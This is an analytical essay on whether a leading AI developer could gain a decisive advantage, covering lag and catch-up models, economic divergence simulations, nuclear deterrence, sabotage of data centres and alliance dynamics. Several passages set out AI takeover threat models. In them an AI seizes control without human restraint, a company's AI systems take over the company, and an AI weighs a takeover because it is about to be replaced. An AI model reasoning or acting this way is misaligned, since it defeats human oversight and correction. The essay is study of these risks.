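
After 17 months the follower is still six months behind, but the leader's software is now about 50 times as efficient as the follower's. At the pace before automation, a gain of that size would have taken more than two years. The follower automates its own research in month 6, long before the leader has finished its take-off, but still falls further behind in capability. Bostrom likewise argued that a second project might begin its take-off before the first has completed one, and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

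The gap in month 17 depends heavily on the starting lag. A four-month lag, the estimated lag of open models, would produce a gap of about 24-fold, compared with only 3.4-fold for a one-month lag.

The size of the lead depends even more on whether the doublings get shorter or longer. The ever-growing gap that Amadori and colleagues describe appears here only because the doublings keep getting shorter. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the one before, the same six-month lag would give the first mover less than a twofold lead after 17 months.

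A limit on software gains would make the leader's advantage temporary. Suppose software can become no more than 512 times as efficient as it was when the leader automated. The leader reaches that limit in month 17 and the follower reaches it in month 23. The gap closes slowly at first. Three months before the follower catches up, the leader's software is still about 15 times as efficient, and about two weeks before, it is twice as efficient. In total, the leader has at least a tenfold advantage for about six months.

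Raising the limit to a millionfold would make the leader's advantage much larger. The leader would reach the limit only six weeks later than before, and would then be about 60,000 times ahead. The follower would still reach the limit six months after the leader. But the leader's last doubling would have to take 18 hours, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last months.

### If the follower depends on the leader

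In the example, neither developer affects the other's progress. But real followers copy the leader, and Gan shows that copying affects how long they would need to catch a leader that had stopped.

In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the capability gap *G* each month. Copying closes a fixed share δ (delta) of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

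catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG/a.

The number u compares the follower's progress from copying with the progress it makes by itself, at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, dividing the catch-up time by its original lag gives

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

For a follower that starts six months behind, the formula gives these results:

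| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 94% | 18 months |

A follower that copies a lot takes longer to catch up because it gradually runs out of things to copy. Near the end, it has to rely on its own research, which may be slow. If the leader hit the limit to software gains, a follower like this that had been only six months behind might need a year to reach it, which would double the leader's window.

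Gan's main calibration assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, again from the AI Futures Project's scenario. For both to hold in the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows, about 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from copying. That percentage follows from the two assumed times, so it isn't evidence about how much any real developer copies. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

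A follower also can't overtake the leader by copying, since there is nothing left to copy once they are level. In Gan's calibration, the leader normally uses half its computing power to make AI more capable. It could cut that share to a little under 1% and still never lose first place, provided both sides' computing power kept growing at the same rate. But its lead would shrink, and a tiny lead might be of no use.

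### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual take-off

Most accounts of a decisive lead assume a very sudden take-off, but in 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual one could produce such a lead. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are reasonably common, and he saw a fair chance that one project could keep its lead for several years.

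The leading project would use everything the rest of the world published and keep its own discoveries secret. Britain tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution, when it banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people and designs got out anyway. Kokotajlo thought a company might do better, because spies had decades to steal from the entire British economy but would have only a few years, or even months, to steal from one organisation in a fast-moving AI race.

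A few months later he realised that he had made a serious mistake by treating a lead measured in secret ideas as a lead measured in time. Suppose the rest of the field finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 50 that nobody else knows. The leader is six months ahead. If the field speeds up tenfold, it finds 50 ideas in 18 days, and the leader needs 500 secret ideas to stay six months ahead.

Whether it can find them depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, each accelerates only by its own efforts and the calendar lead stays constant, as with the two cars and the two developers. Suppose instead that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo compares the public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leading car gains a little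 distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

He concluded that for such a project, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual take-off would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century, which nobody did.

A reader asked whether the number of secret ideas might matter more than the number of months. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". But the original argument still doesn't work if the lead is measured in ideas. At 100 ideas a year, the 30-year lead he considered sufficient is 3,000 ideas. A project that starts three years ahead has 300, so it must find 2,700 more before its rivals do, however fast everyone is working.

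Hoarding technology also costs money. Christiano points out in his contribution to Grace's reading group that a technology is usually worth more when more people use it, so a small group with an advantage will normally sell or lease it. A project that refuses may fall behind rivals that sell their inventions and spend the proceeds on research. An AI company can partly avoid this dilemma by charging people to use a model without telling them how it works. A government can also avoid it by paying for a secret project out of taxes.

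Christiano also expects a small group to be overtaken because the rest of the world does more research. Even in wartime, he expects allies to share technology until only a handful of competing factions remain. Grace adds that as long as most of the improvement in AI still comes from outside the leading project, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast as the project.

The disagreement has since narrowed. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo explained that he thought a company might gain control of the United States government through lobbying and activism improved by AI, rather than by going to war with it. This would probably happen after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead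 is probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying and leaks depend partly on people and won't speed up as much as research.

Kokotajlo also suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He doesn't derive the figure, but he is right to focus on the leader's share of research. Automation could raise that share quickly, since a company with millions of machine researchers might discover more by itself than it could learn from everyone else's publications. A second company with millions of its own would then be like the follower in the worked example, staying the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grew.

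### How gaps close

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that anyone can get far enough ahead to defeat their rivals. They argue that if AI improves continuously, being one level ahead may not be enough, though people who favour a race seem to imagine a particular level at which it would be. A country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. These numbers are only illustrative, but if each doubling of software efficiency counted as a level, the leader in the worked example would be fewer than six levels ahead after 17 months.

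Matching the most advanced AI usually takes fewer resources than improving on it. The follower knows which approaches worked and can skip most of the failures. It can also use *distillation*, which means training its own model on large numbers of answers from a rival's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this as one reason a large lead is hard to get. If each improvement needs much more computing power and data than the last, progress gets harder for the leader while the follower imitates what already exists.

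Distillation works only on models that the follower can use. A leader can keep its best model private, so rivals can train only on an older one, but it then loses the income from selling access. It can also stop publishing its research. A leader that expects its lead to be decisive might accept the drawbacks of both for a year.

Staff who leave take knowledge with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that people still moved freely between the leading laboratories and between countries, which they took as a sign that no all-out race had begun. Departing staff may take less knowledge with them as machines do more of the research. If most discoveries are made and recorded by machines, a departing employee may understand only a small part of them.

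Theft could close a gap much more suddenly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which level 5 would protect a developer against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025, and that reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Until companies reach those levels, a determined government could probably steal a model's weights.

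A rival that steals the leader's model doesn't necessarily catch up. It needs enough suitable chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. A participant in Grace's reading group asked why a rival that could see the leader's code wouldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be designed for different hardware. But even a slow theft would narrow the gap a great deal. In the worked example, a follower that cut its lag from six months to one would face a 3.4-fold gap in month 17 instead of a 50-fold one.

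A follower can also make up for worse software with more chips, though mostly at the beginning. On the day the leader automates its research, a follower with 2.5 times as many chips has as much effective compute as the leader. By month 17 it would need 50 times as many if its software had kept to the same curve, though the real requirement would be lower because the extra chips would also speed up its research. A country with plenty of chips and electricity therefore has a much better chance of catching up if it acts before the curve becomes steep.

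When each developer automates its research matters as much as how good its models are. If two companies have equally good AI, but one hands its research to machines while the other spends six months checking that this is safe, the first gains a six-month lead at a time when falling behind is especially damaging. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders being able to tell. Its competitors might not realise that they needed to hurry, steal or negotiate until the gap was large.

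Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open the possibility of a decisive lead. They accept that better algorithms might let a leader escape the rising costs of computing power and data, and that AI might help companies protect their models. Rivals might also sabotage the leader, but nobody knows how far they would go. In the simple game they use to compare strategies, these doubts lower the payoff from 4 to 3 for racing against an opponent who doesn't race. They call the change modest and the numbers crude.

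They also point out that an intelligence explosion would make its developer more likely to lose control of the AI. The developer could slow down to check each new generation, but while progress is accelerating, each month of delay would reduce its lead in capability by more than the month before.

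## When would a lead be decisive?

A leader might dominate its rivals without attacking anyone if its economy grew so much faster than theirs that they could no longer afford to compete. Sytsma's RAND study calls this a *decisive economic advantage*. An early lead in AI produces one if the lead reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower cannot close it with the means it has.

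### Outgrowing everyone else

Sytsma models two competing economies and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap is how much more of the economy's work that AI does, and the hardware gap is how much more computing capacity the leader has to run it. Some versions add a gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. The model assumes AI can do any job a person can. If investment also responds quickly, a leader with technology twice as productive and three times as much effective labour has six times the follower's income.

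Each gap affects the others. Better technology makes AI worth using in more places, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Extra income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use. But the gaps also tend to close, because the follower copies the leader's methods and the leader runs out of easy places to use its AI.

Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations decide the outcome:

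dx/dt = a·x + b·z

dz/dt = c·x + d·z.

Here x is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, and z is the same for deployment. Both are zero when the two sides are level. The number b measures how much the leader learns from deployment, and c how much better technology spreads deployment. In the simulations d is always negative, because deployment gaps tend to close. The sign of a is the main uncertainty. It is negative if copying closes the technology gap, and positive if better AI helps the leader to pull further ahead. The two sides return to parity only if

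a + d < 0 and a·d > b·c.

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so a·d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b·c is only 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If b and c are both 0.9, b·c is 0.81 and the advantage grows, even though each gap would close without the other. The advantage can therefore grow without an intelligence explosion. But if a is positive and d is still negative, a·d is negative and can't exceed b·c, so the gaps always grow.

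A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI, but a richer leader can build hardware faster. If it reinvests enough of its extra income, the shortage holds back the follower more than the leader.

### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

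In about 20% of the runs, the two sides converged. Between 39% and 62% of runs reached a 100-fold income gap within twenty years, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. At that point, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years' entire income to match one year of that spending. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and after twenty years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, so a self-reinforcing lead can still grow too slowly to matter.

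The technology gap reinforced itself in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold difference, and these runs took about ten years on average to get there. Nearly all of the remaining 4% depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. A longer head start helped only modestly. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold difference from 46% to 62%.

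These shares depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and all of those had to diverge whatever the other parameters were. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have made convergence much more common without any new evidence about AI. Sytsma describes the ranges as a way to explore possibilities and says the results are not forecasts.

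Whether a run reached a 100-fold gap depended strongly on the sign of a. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5%). Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives a self-reinforcing technology gap (positive a) a 20% chance should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%, well below the 51% average across all runs.

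Even the 78% may be too high, because the upper limit for a comes from a doubtful calculation. Sytsma imagines that only the leader automates AI research and that this makes its software progress four times as fast. After allowing for copying and for progress that doesn't matter economically, the technology gap grows by a steady 0.53 or so a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma rounds this to 0.5 and uses it as the upper limit for a. But a multiplies the existing gap, so the gap grows faster as it widens. Ignoring the other feedbacks, a twofold lead would grow to nearly 30-fold in five years at the steady rate, but to more than 4,000-fold with a at its upper limit. An intelligence explosion might accelerate like that, but the calculation doesn't show that it would.

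### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap to see whether the follower could have prevented that gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures that make it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

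| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap avoided, technology gap self-reinforcing | 100-fold gap avoided, technology gap not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial is more likely to work if the follower starts early. When the technology gap is self-reinforcing, strong denial that starts while the income gap is still small works about a quarter of the time.

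The contrast between 12% and 93% depends partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers a by 0.06, which can't make it negative if it starts at 0.3 or 0.4. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research would have worked more often. The 93% comes from just over 80 runs, and it applies only if the follower can carry out the policy. At present the United States, usually considered the leader, restricts chip exports to China. A follower could do the same to the leader only if it controlled something the leader's chip industry needed.

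Sytsma doesn't claim that a 100-fold income gap would let the leader coerce anyone. The American economy is already several hundred times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States has not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea also has a powerful neighbour and can threaten Seoul with ordinary artillery, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. But it shows that a very poor country can remain outside a rich one's control.

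### Nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for the ability to subdue rivals in most conflicts while their nuclear deterrents still work. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly make the leader a singleton, because a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities threatens the leader's existence.

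Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could provide a strategic monopoly and that a lead of months might be enough. Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving an attack, so states hide them in submarines or move them around on land. Better sensors and analysis might find the hidden weapons, better missile defences might stop any that survived an attack, and cyberattacks might disrupt the orders to launch. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities and add weapons that nobody has thought of.

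New interceptors would need testing and factories, so a leader in a hurry would have to rely mostly on existing equipment to find and disable its rivals' weapons.

The main counterargument is that the attack would have to work almost perfectly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the United States might be unwilling to lose a major city even to win an all-out war with China. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. If a first strike destroys 90% of them and missile defences stop 90% of the rest, three still get through on average. If both figures rise to 98%, there is still about an 11% chance that at least one does.

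That calculation treats the chance of stopping each warhead as independent, but real failures would come in groups. A single undetected submarine could fire all its missiles, and an error in the defensive software could let through a whole salvo. The leader also couldn't rehearse the attack against its rival's real forces, so it would have to trust its superintelligence's prediction that an untried plan would work. Meanwhile the rival could disperse its weapons or prepare to launch them at the first sign of attack.

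In the 1980s the United States began the Strategic Defense Initiative to protect itself against nuclear missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impenetrable defence proved unfeasible despite heavy spending. This suggests that a leader would need a very large technical advantage over the missiles, which are often decades old but already exist in large numbers. We can't infer from the failure what a superintelligence could design.

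Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar doubt about military power in general. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity. That work suggests that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robots aren't improving fast enough to build them all quickly.

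Deterrence protects a country only against things it would risk destruction to prevent. A leader might win over the rival's allies, control most of world trade and dominate space without giving the rival a good reason to launch. After ten or twenty years, it might also have effective missile defences. The leader would then have become a singleton by outgrowing its rival, but a lead of a few months wouldn't have been enough by itself.

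Deterrence also requires the leader to have something to lose. A machine acting for itself might not care whether cities were destroyed. It would still depend on computers and electricity, at least at first, so a rival could threaten those. But the threat would be much less effective if the machine had copies in several countries, including the rival's.

### Would rivals wait to lose?

The arguments so far assume that the follower lets the leader finish, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it wouldn't. If a state came close to a strategic monopoly, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it, because they would face subjugation if it kept control of its AI and possible extinction if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

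A state would begin by spying on the rival's project, then secretly interfere with its training runs or equipment. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think these attacks would be much easier to carry out than to defend against. Burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build, and spies and hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the great powers are already in this standoff, whether or not they recognise it. To keep it stable, they recommend putting data centres far from cities, agreeing on which attacks count as more serious, and allowing inspections so that states don't bomb data centres that only run ordinary chatbots.

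If the threat works, no state will dare to build up a research lead, so the first superintelligence won't become a singleton that way. But there are good reasons to doubt that the threat would work reliably.

The follower has to notice the danger in time. In the worked example of two developers six months apart, the leader's software was about five times as efficient as the follower's in month 12 and about 50 times as efficient in month 17. A government that wanted clear evidence before starting a war would have roughly five months to get it, reach a decision and act. If it attacked earlier, it might attack a project that would never have threatened anyone.

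Sabotage also slows progress more easily than it ends it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips will keep spreading, so developers will eventually no longer need the huge data centres that are so easy to attack. They add that a state-backed project might become much harder to attack, partly because its own AIs could find and fix security flaws. They still think sabotage might help to gain time in an emergency.

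The greatest danger of bombing the leader's data centres is that it starts a war. A leader with nuclear weapons might retaliate, and its rival knows this, so the stronger the leader's nuclear threat is, the less believable the rival's threat to bomb becomes. Secret sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it is a weaker warning because the leader may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

States have been more willing to attack weak rivals than strong ones, and the likely contenders for superintelligence are strong. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

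Even temporary sabotage could change the outcome. If a follower six months behind delayed the leader by four months, the gap would shrink to two months, and the leader might never get far enough ahead to act. But the leader could also sabotage the follower, probably with better tools.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs a government must hold to race for superintelligence, and argue that these beliefs count against racing. The first is that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage. The second is that rival governments understand this well enough to race as well.

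One consequence is a high risk of war, because the rival will see the project as a threat to its survival. They find only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, which is hard because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Or the rival might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety. Good security makes the problem worse in one respect, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

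An advantage big enough to defeat nuclear powers would also bring a high risk of losing control of the AI, because gaining it probably requires extremely rapid progress. Any machine that can overpower foreign armies could presumably overpower its owner's army too.

Finally, the few people who control the machine would have the same advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American project could end liberal democracy in the United States even if it succeeded in every other way.

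They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both sides get 10 points if neither races and 1 point each if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back.

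The result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2 points, only slightly better than both sides racing. If winning alone were worth 9 points, a government would do better by holding back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to hold back too. If winning alone were worth more than 10, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. Advocates of racing think they could keep control of the machine and use it well, so they would say 2 is too low. The three dangers are reasons to choose a low number, but nobody knows how low it should be.

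In the simple game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, a government gets 3 if it races alone or if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Racing never does worse than restraint, so on these numbers a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the sense that it no longer beats restraint in every case. Their case depends instead on a government's ability to influence its rival, since racing might convince the rival that it has to race too. They don't say whether a government should race if it is certain that its rival will.

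Another weakness is the assumption that both sides understand the situation at the same time. If a government expects its rival to take two years to recognise the importance of superintelligence, it has a reason to race to finish before then and, for a while, little reason to fear an attack. Katzke and Futerman would probably answer that a project large enough to win would soon attract the rival's attention.

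They think states could avoid the race by verifying that nobody is building superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may have seemed likely in 2024. But if a company can start an intelligence explosion by improving software on chips that also serve its customers, inspectors will find it much harder to tell the two apart. They would have to check what the computers were doing as well as count them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could do this without revealing commercial or military secrets, but they call the idea speculative.

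Neither the trap nor the threat of sabotage proves that a lead can't be decisive. The trap is an argument that trying to get a decisive lead is foolish, and one of its premises is that a lead can be decisive. Governments might still try, particularly if they think a rival is about to.

### Several followers together

A leader would also have to overcome any alliance against it. Katzke and Futerman say that a decisive military advantage must hold against "all plausible coalitions of militaries and AI systems". Sytsma's model has only two sides and doesn't include alliances forming.

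Several followers could pool their chips and share their research. Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's AI computing power and three rivals have 20% each. Each rival has half as much as the leader, but together they have one and a half times as much. Pooling would help considerably at the start of an intelligence explosion. But an alliance that formed late couldn't make up the difference with chips, because by month 17 of the worked example it might need up to 50 times as many as the leader.

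An alliance might have more success by withholding supplies from the leader. If its members made the leader's chips, or the machines for making them, they could use the denial policies in Sytsma's model far more effectively than a single poor follower could. The leader would still have the chips it had already bought, so withholding new supplies would slow it much more in a long economic contest than in a software explosion lasting a few months.

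Nuclear-armed allies make a disarming attack harder. If the leader had a 90% chance of completely disarming any one of three rivals, and the chances were independent, it would have a 73% chance of disarming all three. It would also have to attack them at the same time, because an attack on one would warn the others. An alliance would gain this protection only if each member believed the others would risk destruction on its behalf.

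Alliances can also fail to form. Each follower might prefer to let the others take the risk of opposing the leader. The leader could offer one of them medicines, money or access to its second-best AI in return for staying out. Such an offer would be cheap for a leader with a rapidly growing economy, and a follower that expected the leader to win anyway would find it hard to refuse. Governments that distrust one another would also hesitate to share their most advanced AI, and a few months isn't long to negotiate a treaty.

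If the followers, fearing the first superintelligence, did manage to form a lasting alliance that could stop anyone from building one alone, the alliance might itself be a singleton, formed before the superintelligence could become one. Bostrom's definition allows for a singleton that consists of binding agreements.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war to stop it from building its own. The American government didn't do it. Historians disagree about whether it could have, since it had few bombs at first, but the episode is our closest test of how a government behaves with such an advantage.

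In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why a human government might not use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. People usually value a second fortune less than the first, so they don't bet everything they have on a coin toss to double it. They follow moral rules even when breaking them would benefit them. They are often unsure whether a plan will work. A group that seizes power has to worry that some of its members will turn on the rest. A takeover may also kill many people and cost a lot of money.

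He argues that these restraints might not apply to an AI. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, it would accept the coin toss at slightly better than even odds. It might not follow human moral rules. It might be much better at judging whether a plan would work, and copies of it with the same goals might have no reason to betray one another. A large enough advantage would also let it take over with little effort or loss.

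One reply is that today's AI systems don't closely resemble this picture. Developers train them on human writing and then to follow rules, so they may absorb some human restraint. A developer could also try to give an AI modest goals that it could satisfy without taking over the world, though Bostrom foresaw that it might still seek control to be certain of achieving them. Training can reduce this danger, but nobody has tested whether learned restraint would persist in a machine powerful enough to ignore it.

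Caution could also restrain an AI without morals. If it thought an attempt to take control had a 95% chance of success, but expected to get most of what it wanted by cooperating, it might prefer to cooperate. But it would have little reason to wait if its developers planned to replace it next month with a model that had different goals.

When a government controls the machine, the government's restraint matters more, but having the machine could weaken that restraint. Today, a president who wanted to conquer the world would need help from generals, soldiers, engineers and officials, many of whom might refuse. Obedient machines could do most of their jobs. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would therefore have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This would protect against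 bad leaders only if the machine interpreted the principles well, and leaders would have to accept a weapon that could disobey them.

A government could also end up with far more control than it wanted. One that only wanted to stop others from building a dangerous superintelligence would have to watch every large data centre in the world and be able to shut any of them down, permanently and against the owner's wishes. That would be a large step towards a singleton, even if the government left everything else alone. The government would also be under pressure to act quickly, because it could no longer force others to comply once the second mover caught up.

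### How long it lasts and how long it takes

A lead is decisive if the leader can use it before it disappears. Its size matters too, but a hundredfold advantage that lasts a week may be less useful than a threefold advantage that lasts ten years.

| Way of using the lead | Rough time needed | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with existing equipment | Days or weeks | Victims restore their systems or retaliate |
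| New weapons that need testing and factories | A year or two | The second mover catches up, or sabotages the work |
| Outgrowing rivals until they are 100 times poorer | About ten years | The technology gap stops reinforcing itself |

In the worked example with a limit on software gains, the leader had at least a tenfold advantage in software for about six months. That would be long enough for a cyberattack, too short for most new weapons, and far too short for economic dominance.

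The leader doesn't have to finish within the original six months, though, if it can use part of that time to delay its rival. Suppose each operation takes two months to prepare and sets the rival back by three. The lead would grow to seven months after the first operation and eight after the second. It would never run out, and the leader could eventually build whatever weapons or factories it needed. If each operation set the rival back by only one month, the lead would shrink by a month each time and run out after a year.

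The follower would learn from each attack, so later ones would probably achieve less. It could also disperse its computers, ask other countries for help, or threaten war if the attacks continued. A short lead would become permanent only if the leader kept gaining more time from its attacks than it spent on them, against a rival that knew what the leader was trying to do and might have nuclear weapons.
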